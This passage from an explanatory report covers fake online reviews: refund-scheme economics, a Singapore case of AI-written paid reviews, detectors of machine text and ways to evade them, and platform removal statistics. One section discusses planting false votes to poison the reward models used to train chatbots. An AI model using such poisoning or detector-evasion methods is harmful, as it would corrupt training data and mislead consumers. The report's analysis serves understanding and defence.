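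Sellers who bought fake reviews might also have cut prices or advertised, so higher sales after a campaign don't prove that the reviews caused them. Sherry He and colleagues found a comparison group in a short period when Amazon deleted reviews in bulk. Sellers who had bought reviews just before the deletions behaved much like others who bought reviews, but didn't get the boost in ratings. The comparison showed that the fake reviews caused a significant increase in sales.

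Sherry He and colleagues found that sellers bought fake reviews mostly for low-quality products. When the sellers stopped buying reviews, the share of one-star reviews rose sharply, even for new products, and the complaints focused on quality. Some economists had argued that fake reviews could be harmless because the makers of good products might buy the most. Good products keep the customers they win, so they gain the most from early attention. If that argument were right, bought ratings would mostly agree with real preferences and would add little error to a dataset built from them.

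### What one false rating costs

The refund makes up most of the price of a bought review, but the seller gets part of it back when Amazon pays out for the sale. He and colleagues give the net cost as:

cost = P × (1 − λ + τ + F + c) + commission

P is the product's price, λ is the share of the price left after production costs, τ is sales tax (about 6.6%), F is the PayPal fee (2.9%), and c is Amazon's cut (usually 8% or 15%). The commission is an extra payment to the reviewer. Only about 15% of products offered one, and the average was $6.24.

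If a $25 product costs $15 to make, Amazon takes 8%, and there is no commission, a fake review costs the seller about $19. Each additional sale to a real customer earns $8, so the review pays for itself after 2.4 sales. If the product costs $20 to make, the review costs about $24 and each sale earns $3, so the seller needs 8.1 sales. Shoddy goods with high margins therefore offer the best return on fake reviews, which fits the one-star complaints that came later.

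The purchase requirement also helps protect competitors from fake negative reviews. To post a one-star review as a confirmed buyer, a seller has to pay a rival the full price of the product, and may share the benefit with many other sellers. For this reason, He and colleagues expected few fake negative reviews on Amazon, whereas Mayzlin and colleagues found signs of them on TripAdvisor, where reviewers didn't have to buy anything. Votes between two chatbot answers lack this protection, because choosing the worse answer is no more expensive than choosing the better one.

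The table divides the cost of a bought product review into five parts. The last column is a judgment about language models, based on what each part involves.

| Part of the cost | What the seller pays for | Effect of language models |
|---|---|---|
| Text | A detailed review that sounds like a customer | Nearly free |
| Account | A person whose account has a history of reviews | Small so far |
| Proof of purchase | Goods, tax and fees, about $19 in the example | None |
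| Avoiding removal | Reviews that don't resemble each other or arrive suspiciously | Cheaper wording, but little help with the rest |
| Legal risk | Possible penalties and public exposure | None |

A forum vote requires no text or purchase. Nearly all of its cost comes from obtaining an account and avoiding removal, so cheaper text does little to lower that cost directly. Language models matter more for building trusted accounts, because accounts earn trust partly by posting and a model can write months of plausible posts. Lam and Riedl also counted CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out software, among the costs of an attack, and AI systems that can read images have weakened them. If models can supply both the posting history and the puzzle answers, accounts will become cheaper, which will lower the cost of false votes.

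### Free text and paid people in Singapore

AsiaOne's *AI-generated reviews, paid Telegram reviewers* (2026) describes a September 2026 case in which, according to Singapore's competition watchdog, one provider sold fake reviews to about 100 businesses, including funeral services, hair studios and restaurants. The provider used AI to write reviews but still had to pay Telegram reviewers. It sold packages for between $139 and $219, presumably in Singapore dollars. The case was the watchdog's largest fake review investigation by number of businesses.

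The provider allegedly used generative AI to write reviews that varied in style and included local details. An online dashboard could generate new reviews from a business's genuine four- and five-star Google reviews, and clients could edit the results before publication. He still recruited people through the messaging service Telegram and paid them to post the prepared reviews and star ratings.

He had automated the writing and even the customer service, so he would presumably have automated the posting too if accounts had been as easy to produce. He may have had other reasons to use people, but the arrangement fits Douceur's argument. The software could write as any number of different customers, but each one still needed an account that a platform would accept.

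The packages also included replacements for reviews that platforms removed, up to 30% of the number bought. The provider evidently expected some removals, but the cap doesn't show how many there were, because he may have set it to protect himself if platforms removed most of the reviews.

He has since admitted generating fake reviews and recruiting and paying the people who posted them. Of the 47 businesses in the first phase of the investigation, 45 admitted buying reviews. Two declined to give the undertakings the agency wanted, and the remaining businesses are part of a second phase.

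### Legal risk

In the United States, the FTC's 2024 rule on reviews lets the agency seek civil penalties from businesses that knowingly buy or sell fake ones. In Britain, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act has prohibited fake reviews since April 2025, and the Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without first going to court.

Enforcement has been much milder than these powers suggest. The 45 Singapore businesses must find and remove their fake reviews, tighten their internal controls and display a public apology for six months. Osborne (2026) says in *Five Stars Only*, a report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, that the British authority has opened several investigations into large platforms. Canada's Competition Bureau is examining whether Amazon has a "business interest" in leaving fake reviews up, but has not made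 a finding against the company.

A local hair studio has a name and an address, so an apology on its door is a real punishment. Many online sellers are harder to reach. He and colleagues found US trademark records for the sellers of about 70% of the products they studied, and 84% of those products had sellers in mainland China. Osborne also notes that enforcement in Canada is harder because many participants are outside the country. Someone who casts false votes on chatbot answers is even less likely to be punished, because the laws mainly cover reviews of goods and services.

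### Who would pay to influence AI training

For most sellers, planting votes to poison the reward model used to train a chatbot would be a poor investment. A seller who buys reviews can see within weeks whether they worked, but someone who plants votes would have to guess whether a developer will collect them, whether they will survive filtering and how much influence the resulting reward model will have. Finding out might take a year, and the developer would probably never publish the answer. Sellers could influence chatbots faster by posting fake reviews for them to find through web search.

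Others may judge the investment differently. Lam and Riedl noted that an attacker might want to damage a whole recommender so that its users move to a competitor. Friedman and Resnick allowed for malicious players who enjoy causing trouble. A government or political movement has no sales target to meet, so it might accept a low chance of slightly changing how a popular model discusses one subject. An AI company gains directly when its own model wins public votes. Fear of exposure restrained hotel chains and would also restrain a large AI company, but it would hardly affect an anonymous group with no brand to protect.

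A successful attack on preference data could also have longer-lasting effects than one on product ratings. Amazon can delete a fake review and correct the product's average the same day, but a developer who learns after training that some votes were false has to find them in the dataset and train again, or try to correct the model's behavior in some other way.

The three field studies of reviews contain no example of anyone buying ratings to influence AI training. The research teams were very unlikely to find one, because all three collected their data before ChatGPT existed.

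False votes could contaminate training data even if nobody plans to influence an AI model. Suppose a company buys upvotes so that more forum readers see an answer recommending its software. If enough of those readers buy the software, the votes pay for themselves. A developer who later downloads the forum's data will also get the false votes, at no extra cost to the company and perhaps without its knowledge. This contamination would be heaviest where there is something to sell, so a reward model would be more likely to learn a false preference about web hosting than about set theory.

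## How platforms detect fake and machine-written reviews

To catch a false review, a platform can check its wording, the account's activity, and whether the reviewer bought the product. From the wording, a platform can at best learn who or what wrote the text, which doesn't settle whether the opinion is real. Someone who bought a kettle, for example, might have a chatbot tidy up her review of it.

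### Training a detector of machine-written text

Most text detectors are classifiers. A developer collects texts by people and texts by language models, labels them, and trains a network to output the probability that a machine wrote a given text. The operator then picks a threshold and flags everything above it. A lower threshold catches more machine-written text but also flags more text written by people.

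Detecting machine-written text does not require a complex system. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) added a single scoring layer to RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, and trained the whole network on public collections of human and machine text. The resulting detector roughly matched or beat the specialized detectors other researchers had designed for the same collections.

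Schäfer, Mofreh and Steinebach (2026), in *Ghostwriters of the Marketplace*, applied the same method to reviews. They had six language models write 78,724 Google reviews, each based on a short summary of a real review from before 2018. To make detection hard, they varied the prompts and tone and asked for spelling mistakes in some reviews. Their detector's F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of machine texts caught, was 99.98% on reviews held back from training, but on RAID, an outside benchmark, it was 41% for film reviews, 36% for news and 30% for Reddit posts.

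Unfamiliar language models do not fully explain the drop. When Schäfer and colleagues used prompts similar to those behind the training data, the detector scored above 99% on reviews by three models it had never encountered, including reviews of health apps. It also caught every RAID film review by ChatGPT or GPT-4. But RAID differs from the training data in its subjects, prompts and models (some as old as GPT-2), so the test can't show how much each difference matters. The high scores may also depend on traces that the similar prompts left in the text.

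To isolate the effect of subject matter, Shen and colleagues trained a detector on nine of the ten subject areas in one collection and tested it on the tenth, keeping the language models the same. It performed well below its usual level. Performance dropped further when the test texts came from a different collection. With the threshold set to flag 1% of human texts, a detector trained on academic peer reviews caught 99.9% of machine-written peer reviews but only 3.4% of the machine texts in a mixed collection. A detector learns whatever differences separate the human and machine texts in its training data, and some of those differences don't hold in other texts. Human writing on an unfamiliar subject was often scored as almost certainly machine-written. Training on more collections did not close the gap, though a few labeled examples from the new subject closed part of it.

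Commercial detectors do much better. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested three of them, along with an openly available RoBERTa detector trained on GPT-2's output. The best, Pangram, wrongly flagged 0.5% of human Amazon reviews and missed at most 0.5% of machine-written ones. GPTZero wrongly flagged 2.4% and missed up to 5%. The old RoBERTa detector wrongly flagged 31% and missed between a quarter and half of the machine-written reviews. These figures somewhat overstate how accurate the detectors would be in practice, because Jabarian and Imas chose the thresholds that worked best on the test texts, which a platform can't do without knowing which reviews are machine-written. Cost is no obstacle, since a platform could screen a million reviews for about $1,600 at Pangram's average price for short passages.

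Short texts and deliberately disguised ones are harder to classify. Pangram's false-alarm rate rose to 1.9% for Amazon reviews under 50 words. When passages were altered with StealthGPT, a tool that rewrites machine text to sound human, GPTZero missed about half or more in most categories, while Pangram still caught nearly all the longer ones. The research group Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of the three commercial detectors on passages of about 500 words. The detectors caught almost everything that newer models wrote from a plain prompt, but missed 10% to 18% when the models first saw five passages by a particular author and imitated the style. The Singapore provider's dashboard gave its model similar material to imitate, because it generated reviews from a business's genuine ones.

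Amazon and Trustpilot accept AI help with wording, so they need to distinguish a customer's opinion that AI has edited from one that AI has invented. Researchers have tried this on academic peer reviews. *Sem-Detect* (2026) sorts these reviews into human, AI-refined and AI-generated. Its F1 score fell from 84% to about 70% on unfamiliar data, but 97% of the reviews it labelled AI-generated were AI-generated, because it put uncertain cases in the refined group. In *PeerReveal*, Li, Duarte and Li (2026) compare a review's claims with those that AI models make about the same paper. They also trained a small model to write reviews that are hard to detect, then trained the detector on those reviews, which raised its F1 score from 70.5% to 82.4% on varied sources.

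A similar comparison might work for products. A model reviewing a kettle can draw only on its training data, the listing and the prompt, so its review may resemble other machine-written reviews of that kettle. The seller could avoid detection by adding a few invented details to the prompt.

### Asking people or chatbots

Without specific training, people and language models do little better than chance at identifying fake reviews. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) mixed 25 real Amazon reviews with 25 written by ChatGPT o1 and asked 288 British adults to tell them apart. The researchers had prompted the model to use slang, vary the length and include about five mistakes per ten reviews. Participants were right 50.8% of the time. They judged 66% of the real reviews and 64% of the fake ones to be real. Their confidence averaged 67 out of 100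 and was unrelated to their accuracy.

Readers were suspicious of praise, so they caught enthusiastic fakes more often than critical ones and wrongly doubted many enthusiastic real reviews. A fabricated complaint about a competitor is therefore more likely to get past readers than fabricated praise.

Meng and colleagues tested seven language models on the same 50 reviews, and the models scored between 36% and 50%. Most of them classified nearly every review as real. ChatGPT o1 detected only about 1% of the fakes, even though it had generated them.

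The paper's subtitle calls fake reviews "indistinguishable to humans and machines", which overstates the findings for machines because Meng and colleagues tested only general chatbots from early 2025, not trained detectors. Jabarian and Imas used different reviews, so the results aren't directly comparable, but together they suggest that a platform should use a trained classifier rather than simply ask a chatbot. The reviews assumed to be real in the first experiment may also have included fakes, since some Amazon reviews are paid for.

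### What accounts do

Reviewers' behavior has long been stronger evidence of fake reviews than their wording. Detectors that relied on wording failed to transfer from one source of fakes to another long before chatbots were writing reviews. Earlier researchers had paid online workers a dollar each to invent hotel reviews, and classifiers could spot these from the wording about 90% of the time. In *What Yelp Fake Review Filter Might Be Doing?*, Mukherjee, Venkataraman and colleagues (2013) trained a classifier on the same invented reviews and used it to predict which Chicago hotel and restaurant reviews Yelp had filtered out. It was right only 52% to 55% of the time. Training on Yelp's own reviews raised this to about 68%.

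Mukherjee and colleagues then added five facts about each reviewer:

- the most reviews posted in one day
- the share of reviews with four or five stars
- the average length of the reviews
- how far the ratings differed from other people's ratings of the same businesses
- how closely any two of the reviews resembled each other

With these, accuracy rose to 86%. Three-quarters of the reviewers with filtered reviews had posted at least six reviews in a day, while 90% of the others had never posted more than three in a day.

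The accuracy figures come from samples in which Yelp had filtered half the reviews. In the full data, it had filtered about one in seven, and the wording-based classifier's F1 score was only about 32%. Because the labels came from Yelp's filter, the 86% figure measures agreement with Yelp, not success at finding fraud. If Yelp already filtered by behavior, behavior would predict its decisions well even when they were wrong. Mukherjee and colleagues take the result as a sign that Yelp was doing a reasonable job, but it doesn't rule out that Yelp was consistently filtering out reviews from some honest people.

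A manipulator can avoid most of these signs by posting slowly and varying the ratings, but connections between accounts are harder to hide. *Graph Learning for Fake Review Detection* describes work by Li and colleagues on "co-bursting", in which several fake reviewers review the same set of products within a short time. One burst of reviews can be innocent, for example after a restaurant appears on television. It is much less likely that the same twenty strangers would independently review several unrelated products in the same week. Kaghazgaran and colleagues found that manipulators' individual behavior differed only slightly from that of regular users, so their system starts with known manipulators and looks for accounts connected to them.

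Some of these methods don't need the review text. *A CNN-based misleading video detection model* summarizes work by Akoglu and colleagues, who treat reviews as a network that joins reviewers to products and look for fraud in the links. Sellers who recruit reviewers from the same Facebook groups would leave such links, because the same people take many of the jobs.

The platform also logs each account's devices and internet connections. If forty accounts sign in from one phone, they probably don't belong to forty customers. Checking for shared devices works against one person running many accounts, but the Singapore provider's recruits presumably had their own phones. If a recruit posts one paid review a month among honest ones, there is very little evidence for any behavioral method to detect.

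### Checking identity and purchase

Instead of looking for signs of fraud, a platform can verify reviews by linking each one to a confirmed transaction or experience. Meng and colleagues argue that review systems without trustworthy purchase checks are now open to automated fraud. These checks make fraud more expensive, because someone who uses software to write a thousand reviews of a kettle would also have to buy a thousand kettles.

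Purchase verification confirms that a reviewer bought the product, but not that the opinion is sincere. When a seller in Sherry He and colleagues' study refunded a recruited reviewer through PayPal, Amazon saw only an ordinary order from an ordinary account. The resulting review would pass a purchase check, an identity check and a text detector, since a person wrote it after receiving the product. Amazon could identify it only through links between accounts or evidence from the recruitment groups.

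Purchase checks exclude honest reviewers who bought the product elsewhere or received it as a gift. Forum posts and chatbot answers don't involve a purchase, so a platform can at most check who is voting on them. An identity check would stop one person from voting repeatedly, but people could still sell their votes.

### Readers as detectors

Readers' votes might push false reviews out of sight without any help from the platform. In *Generative AI and the Perceived Quality of User-Generated Content*, Knight, Bart and Yang (2025) tested part of this idea. They used ZeroGPT, a commercial detector, to flag machine-written text among 79,233 Yelp reviews of San Francisco restaurants and 124,513 Amazon reviews of camera and video products. After ChatGPT's release, flagged reviews received about 0.9 fewer "useful" votes on Yelp (16.6% of a standard deviation), where the average review had 1.3, and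 about 4.6 fewer "helpful" votes on Amazon (14.2% of a standard deviation), where the average was 6.5.

Many of the flagged reviews were probably human, because ZeroGPT flagged about 1.5% of Yelp reviews and 3% of Amazon reviews even before ChatGPT came out. Knight and colleagues therefore compared votes before and after the release. Before it, flagged Yelp reviews got about as many votes as others, and flagged Amazon reviews got more. Amazon readers apparently rewarded a polished style until they began to associate it with chatbots. The researchers also followed the same Yelp reviewers over time and found that they got fewer votes as a larger share of their reviews was flagged, but only if they lacked Yelp's "Elite" badge. The Amazon result was too imprecise to confirm the pattern.

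An experiment with 292 people tested the effect of AI authorship separately from the effect of an AI label. Participants read either a real Yelp review or ChatGPT's rewrite of it, and were told, sometimes falsely, that a customer or ChatGPT had written it. The "written by ChatGPT" label lowered authenticity ratings by roughly two points on a seven-point scale and helpfulness ratings by about one. When participants believed a customer had written the review, their ratings of the originals and the rewrites did not differ significantly. Because ChatGPT had reworded real customers' reviews, the experiment doesn't show how readers would rate a review of an experience that ChatGPT had made up.

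In another experiment, participants who saw no labels were only 7 percentage points more likely to judge a review as mostly AI-written if ZeroGPT had flagged it.

Votes are therefore a poor filter for false reviews. Readers penalize text that looks machine-written, so an honest review that sounds like a chatbot may lose votes while a fabricated one with typos that make it look human keeps them. A reward model trained on "helpful" votes could learn to avoid the style readers currently associate with AI without getting any better at recognizing honest reviews. Because of the Amazon reversal, models trained on votes from 2021 and from 2024 may also learn opposite preferences about the same style.

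Knight and colleagues found that telling readers a review came from a "verified in-person experience" removed nearly all of the penalty for AI writing or editing, so they recommend that platforms expand badge programs. Their main analysis left out participants who didn't believe the verification, so a real badge may reassure fewer people. A badge would also reassure readers about a verified review that a seller had paid for.

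### When platforms remove genuine reviews

The signs that identify a manipulator also fit some honest customers. Luca and Zervas found that Yelp's filter was more likely to catch extreme ratings and reviews from new accounts, according to MarTech's *Yelp More Likely To Filter Extreme Reviews & New Accounts*. Someone who opens an account to give a restaurant the lowest rating because its food poisoned her fits both descriptions. Mukherjee and colleagues report that Yelp acknowledges some false positives and considers them a smaller problem than having no filter.

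Google's removals show a similar pattern. *Google Maps businesses lose 1.95% of new reviews in 7 days* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Reviewflowz, which sells review management software, checked about 9,000 randomly chosen business profiles every day for two weeks in August 2026. Of 25,895 new reviews, 1.95% disappeared within a week. One-star reviews and reviews by first-time reviewers were among the most likely to disappear. The company couldn't see why a review disappeared, so the figure includes fraudulent reviews that Google caught, honest reviews it removed by mistake and, presumably, some that reviewers withdrew. If many of the removed one-star reviews were genuine, the removals made the remaining ratings too favorable.

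Amazon has also mistaken shoppers for bots. Some customers could see only eight reviews per product and had to appeal for full access, according to TechSpot's *Amazon blocked some shoppers from seeing reviews after mistaking them for AI* (2026). Amazon called the cases isolated and said that safeguards against automated copying can catch real customers. It would not say how many people it had blocked or what had triggered the blocks. The two shoppers TechSpot names both read reviews in unusual depth. Another user said the limit persisted across several accounts and new browser profiles. If so, Amazon probably linked the accounts through something like the device or internet connection.

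These safeguards protect reviews from being copied, not faked, but they misclassify genuine users just as fake-review detection does. A shopper carefully comparing many products looks like a bot, in the same way that a customer's angry first review looks like an attack.

### Stars, votes and downloaded data

Many reviews contain little text for detectors to analyze. Knight and colleagues had to drop 23.3% of their Yelp reviews because they were too short for ZeroGPT. In a sample of 1,000 Amazon reviews, Meng and colleagues found an average length of 30 words, and a tenth had fewer than four. Upvotes and star ratings without a written review contain no text. An honest upvote and a purchased one produce identical records, so platforms can distinguish them only by the account's behavior and identity.

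The platform holds most of that evidence, and someone who downloads the data usually gets little of it. The table shows what each can typically see.

| Evidence | The platform | Someone who downloads reviews | Someone who downloads vote totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Yes | Yes | None for the vote itself |
| The account's other activity | Yes | Partly, if the data includes user IDs | No |
| Timing | Exact | Usually at least the date | Rarely for individual votes |
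| Devices and connections | Yes | No | No |
| Purchase | Yes, if made on its own site | At most a "verified" label | No |
| Later removals | Yes | Only by downloading again | Only by downloading again |

Outsiders can run some checks on review datasets. The Google data that Schäfer and colleagues used includes user IDs, and they kept only reviewers with at least ten reviews to make the human texts more trustworthy. An outsider with such data could also calculate most of the five facts about reviewers that Mukherjee and colleagues used. Forum vote totals allow none of these checks. A total may show that an answer has twelve upvotes, but not whether twelve people cast them. WorldPM's 15 million Stack Exchange pairs came from such totals.

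Dataset builders therefore depend on whatever cleaning the platform had done by the day they copied the data. They usually can't tell how thorough it was, because platforms keep their methods secret so that manipulators can't work around them. Yelp was a partial exception when Mukherjee and colleagues studied it, because it let the public read the reviews it had filtered out, though it didn't disclose why it had filtered them.

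## How much of the public feedback is machine-made

Platforms keep their detection methods secret, but most of the large ones publish how many reviews they remove. Some outsiders run AI detectors over published text, and one research team has looked for shifts in star ratings around the dates when AI tools improved. Together, this evidence suggests that software wrote a few percent of product reviews. There is almost no evidence about forum votes, which matter more for training reward models.

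### What platforms remove

The table gives the latest totals for five platforms. The Google Maps figures come from Samantaray's *New ways we’re protecting businesses on Maps* (2026), and the Trustpilot figures come from NewsIreland.EU's *Trustpilot removes 7.8 million fake reviews* (2026). Yelp, Tripadvisor (2025) and Amazon published their own figures. Tripadvisor's are older because it reports only every two years.

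| Platform | Year | Blocked or removed | Share of submissions | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Maps | 2025 | Over 292 million | About 23% | Any breach of content policy |
| Trustpilot | 2025 | 7.8 million | 11% | Reviews judged fake |
| Yelp | 2025 | About 2.4 million | 11% | Reviews removed by staff or along with closed accounts |
| Tripadvisor | 2024 | 2.7 million | 8.7% | Reviews judged fraudulent |
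| Amazon | 2025 | "Hundreds of millions" | Not published | Suspected fake reviews |

The Google percentage compares the blocked reviews with the more than 1 billion that Google published.

Most of what platforms remove is probably not machine-written. Tripadvisor removed 214,000 reviews in 2024 because it identified them as AI-generated, or 0.7% of the 31.1 million it received. Even if all of them were also fraudulent, they made up less than 8% of the fraud it caught. More than half of the fraud was "review boosting", in which owners, employees or others connected to a business praise it. Tripadvisor linked another 360,000 removed reviews to schemes in which businesses reward their staff for positive reviews.

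Yelp filtered out nearly 500,000 suspected AI-generated reviews in 2025, or about 2.3% of the 22 million it received. Tripadvisor also rejects AI-written reviews, to avoid what it calls a "sea of sameness". Both companies' counts therefore include reviews from honest customers who wanted help with their wording, and omit any machine-written reviews the companies failed to recognize.

Platforms also remove reviews for reasons other than fraud. In the United States, Yelp took down over 193,700 reviews in 2025 after users or businesses reported them, and only a quarter of those failed to reflect a first-hand experience. It removed about 80,000 more when businesses attracted sudden public attention, mostly through viral posts on social media. Many of the people who attack a restaurant they have never visited are real and sincerely angry. Their reviews are fake as ratings because they aren't based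 on a visit, but people can write them without a machine.

Year-to-year changes are just as hard to interpret. The share of reviews that Yelp removed rose from 3% in 2024, according to its report for that year, to 11% in 2025, but a scam involving fake airline support numbers may explain much of the increase. Yelp closed over 1.3 million accounts in 2025, more than twice as many as the year before, and about 890,000 of them belonged to the scam. Closing an account also deletes its reviews.

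Google blocked or removed more than 240 million reviews in 2024, according to its *New ways AI helps keep business information trustworthy*. That number then rose by about a fifth, while the number of accounts Google restricted from posting fell from over 900,000 to about 782,000. Amazon's figures don't show whether the number of reviews it blocked rose or fell. It blocked more than 275 million suspected fake reviews in 2024, and its other figure, "hundreds of millions", could be more or less than that.

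Trustpilot's removals grew faster than its submissions in 2025. The site removed 4.5 million reviews in 2024, when users posted 61 million, according to SalesTechStar's *Trustpilot Trust Report*. At the same rate of 7.4%, it would have removed about 5.2 million in 2025, when users submitted 70 million. It removed about 7.8 million, and the extra 2.6 million could come from more fraud, better detection or a stricter standard. In its 2025 results statement, Trustpilot reports both an increase in fake reviews across the industry and more sophisticated detection. A year earlier, it credited improved systems for a 53% rise in automatic removals, according to TechInformed. Fraudsters do have a growing reason to target the site, because ChatGPT cites it so often. One tracking company ranked it fifth among all domains ChatGPT cited in January 2026.

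The larger problem for someone building a dataset is that removed reviews usually can't be downloaded, so what matters is how many false reviews remain. The number removed doesn't show this unless we also know what share of fakes the platform catches. Suppose all 7.8 million reviews that Trustpilot removed were fake. If it caught 90% of all fakes, about 870,000 were left, or 1.4% of the reviews still on the site. If it caught half, 7.8 million were left, or 12.5%.

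Trustpilot's automated systems made 91% of its removals, according to Business Quarter's *AI discovery increases scrutiny of review integrity* (2026). This figure is software's share of the fakes that were caught. It excludes fakes that nobody noticed, so it doesn't measure the share of all fakes that were caught.

Some fake reviews certainly get through. Which? bought fake reviews as a test and found that one of the paid reviewers had also given five stars to a business with a Trustpilot score of 4.9 from 974 reviews. Of that business's five-star ratings, 91% came from people who had never reviewed anything else. Trustpilot had already posted a warning about the business but left its score in place. In March 2026, Italy's competition authority fined Trustpilot €4 million over the authenticity and representativeness of its reviews. Trustpilot disputes the findings and said it would appeal.

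### Running a detector over published reviews

A detector survey samples reviews that are still online, so it measures what platforms miss. The best-known one for product reviews comes from Pangram, the company whose detector did best in Jabarian and Imas's tests. Pangram collected 30,000 reviews of 500 best-selling products in ten categories, and its detector flagged 909 (3%) as AI-generated with high confidence (Spero, 2025, *Three percent of front-page Amazon reviews are now AI-generated*).

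Pangram sells the detector, so it benefits when people worry about AI text, but the result is modest enough that this is not a strong reason to doubt it. The choice of sample matters more, because Pangram looked only at each product's first page of reviews, which shoppers see most. The share of AI-written reviews could be quite different among the many reviews on later pages or for obscure products.

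The detector's own errors also affect the estimate. Suppose software wrote a share p of the reviews. The detector correctly flags some of these, at a hit rate h, and wrongly flags some human reviews, at a false-positive rate a. The flagged share f is then hp + a(1 − p), and solving for p gives:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (hit rate − false-positive rate)

If a detector flags 3% of reviews and catches 90% of the machine-written ones, a false-positive rate of 1% gives a true machine-written share of (3 − 1)/(90 − 1), or about 2.2%. If the false-positive rate is 3%, the true share is zero, because false positives alone would account for every flag. Some detectors may have a rate that high, as ZeroGPT flagged about 3% of the Amazon reviews in Knight and colleagues' study that were written before ChatGPT existed.

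Pangram's detector is more accurate than that. If its false-positive rate is 0.5%, as Jabarian and Imas measured on Amazon reviews, the true share would be 2.8%. If it is 1.9%, as they measured for reviews under 50 words, the true share would be 1.2%.

Even these error rates are uncertain. The researchers used 1,992 human passages of six types, according to The Decoder. If the types were about equal in size, about 330 passages were Amazon reviews, and a 0.5% error rate means one or two mistakes. With so few mistakes, the true rate could easily be anywhere from almost zero to 2%. Pangram may also have used a stricter threshold in its survey, since it counted only high-confidence flags. A reasonable estimate is that software wrote between 1% and 3% of the reviews in the sample.

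The hit rate affects the estimate less when so few reviews are flagged. Pangram missed 10.1% of the style imitations in Epoch AI's test, or 6.1% if its "mixed" verdicts count as detections, so 90% is a reasonable hit rate to assume for disguised text. If the true hit rate were only 50%, the estimate with a 1% false positive rate would rise from 2.2% to 4.1%.

A detector's misses are harder to measure than its false positives. Anyone can measure false positives by running the detector on text written before chatbots existed. To measure misses, researchers have to generate the machine text themselves, as The Algorithmic Bridge's *How This Small Startup Achieved a Near-Perfect Record Against AI Slop* points out. Their methods may not resemble a careful fraudster's, and nobody can collect a representative sample of the text that has escaped detection.

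Of the 909 flagged reviews, 74% gave five stars, compared with 59% of the human reviews, and 10% gave one star, compared with 22%. Sellers praising their own products would produce this pattern, but so would contented customers who can't think of much to say and have a chatbot write the review. Amazon had marked 93% of the flagged reviews as verified purchases, which also fits both explanations, since recruited reviewers in refund schemes buy the product too. Spero allows for well-meaning customers but says the difference "doesn't matter" because the product may be described inaccurately either way. The difference matters a great deal for preference data, because a contented customer's five stars are a real preference.

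Spero also calls AI-generated reviews illegal under US federal law. That is too broad, because the FTC's rule does not depend on who or what wrote the text.

### Ratings before and after OpenAI's launches

Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026), in *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, used a natural experiment instead of a detector. In a natural experiment, an outside event takes the place of random assignment. They listed ten dates in 2023 and 2024 when OpenAI cut its prices, released a new model, or both. People who rig reviews had no control over these dates and mostly couldn't predict them, so AI is a possible cause of any change in ratings right after them.

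The researchers started with 13.8 million Trustpilot reviews and kept the 2.8 million that users posted in the seven days before and after each event. They then divided these reviews into verified and unverified ones, with the verified reviews as the comparison group because they are harder to fake. A holiday or a general change of mood should affect both groups, so it should drop out of this calculation, known as difference-in-differences:

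effect = (unverified after − unverified before) − (verified after − verified before)

Verified ratings rose by a statistically insignificant 0.0045 stars after the events. Relative to verified reviews, unverified reviews fell by 0.0171 stars on average, their share of one-star reviews rose by 0.34 percentage points, and their share of five-star reviews fell by 0.46 points. The analysis compares each company with itself and allows for differences between weeks. The two groups had moved in parallel during the week before the events, as the method requires. The change was largest three to five days after the events.

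This effect is small. The samples contain about 1.1 million unverified reviews, roughly half of them from after an event. If the shift applied equally to all the post-event reviews, it would amount to about 1,900 reviews over ten separate weeks. This estimate is rough because the analysis weights a company's quiet days the same as its busy ones.

Lerman and colleagues interpret the change as businesses attacking their rivals. They suggest that a business that posts bad reviews of a competitor is harder to trace than one that inflates its own rating, which is easy to identify and punish. A convincing complaint also needs more detail than a convincing compliment, so better models might help more with writing complaints. The effect was strongest for the companies with the fewest and the most reviews. A few bad ratings can seriously hurt a company with only 60 reviews, and a large company has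 more customers to lose.

The study describes its estimate as a lower bound on AI activity, because it measures only the response to each event and includes only reviews that passed Trustpilot's filter. That is correct if AI caused the change, but several findings make the causal link less certain than the abstract suggests.

The attack theory lacks its most direct support, a clear increase in the number of one-star reviews. A wave of attacks should increase that number, but the one-star share can also rise because other reviews become rarer. The overall number of reviews did not change reliably, and in the main specification the number of unverified one-star reviews fell very slightly relative to verified ones. The researchers place no weight on these counts, because the numbers of verified and unverified reviews were not moving in parallel beforehand.

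The text of the reviews gives no support either. Lerman and colleagues expected AI-written reviews to resemble each other, but they found no change in the length of reviews or in how similar each company's reviews were.

After model releases, days on which a company received between 20 and 99 unverified reviews became more common. An organized campaign would look like this. But such days are so rare (about one in a thousand, even when verified reviews are included) that the pattern mostly disappears when each release is analyzed separately.

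The effect came from model releases, and price cuts alone made no measurable difference. Price cuts would not matter because text was already so cheap. An average Trustpilot review has 33 words, so at OpenAI's March 2023 prices a dollar bought about 10,000 of them, excluding the cost of the prompts. It is less clear why better models would matter so quickly, since older ones could already write 33 passable words. One of the releases with a significant effect was o1-mini, a reasoning model. It cost twenty times as much per word as GPT-4o mini, released two months earlier, so a fraudster would have had little reason to switch to it for reviews.

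A launch may also get people to try a chatbot, and some may use it to write complaints they would not otherwise have written. Those reviews would be honest, unverified and mostly negative. Alternatively, Trustpilot's filter may have become better at removing fake praise in those weeks, which would make the remaining reviews look more negative even without an attack. Lerman and colleagues think a change in the filter is unlikely to have affected mainly the smallest and largest companies, but they can't rule it out.

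The paper also relies on only ten events, a weakness that millions of reviews can't fix. Its margins of error treat each company as an independent case, but the companies all share the same ten dates. Anything else that affected unverified reviews in some of those weeks would look like an effect of AI. Repeating the analysis with many sets of randomly chosen dates would show how often a shift of this size occurs by chance.

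Lerman and colleagues use verified reviews as a comparison group, assuming that they contain much less AI text produced for manipulation. That assumption may not hold, because most flagged reviews on Amazon were verified, although Amazon and Trustpilot verify reviews differently. If new models affected both groups on Trustpilot, the difference between them would understate the effect.

The Amazon survey found machine-written reviews more positive than human ones, while the Trustpilot study links better AI with more negative ratings. These results are compatible because Pangram counted all the machine-written reviews on a page, including those by real customers, whereas Lerman and colleagues measured a brief change in one kind of review. Incentives also differ between the sites, since the cost of a purchase discourages attack reviews on Amazon but doesn't apply to unverified reviews on Trustpilot.

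The study shows that unverified ratings shifted slightly around these dates, and AI-assisted attacks are one plausible reason. It measures only changes, so it can't show what overall share of reviews is machine-made.

### The web as a whole

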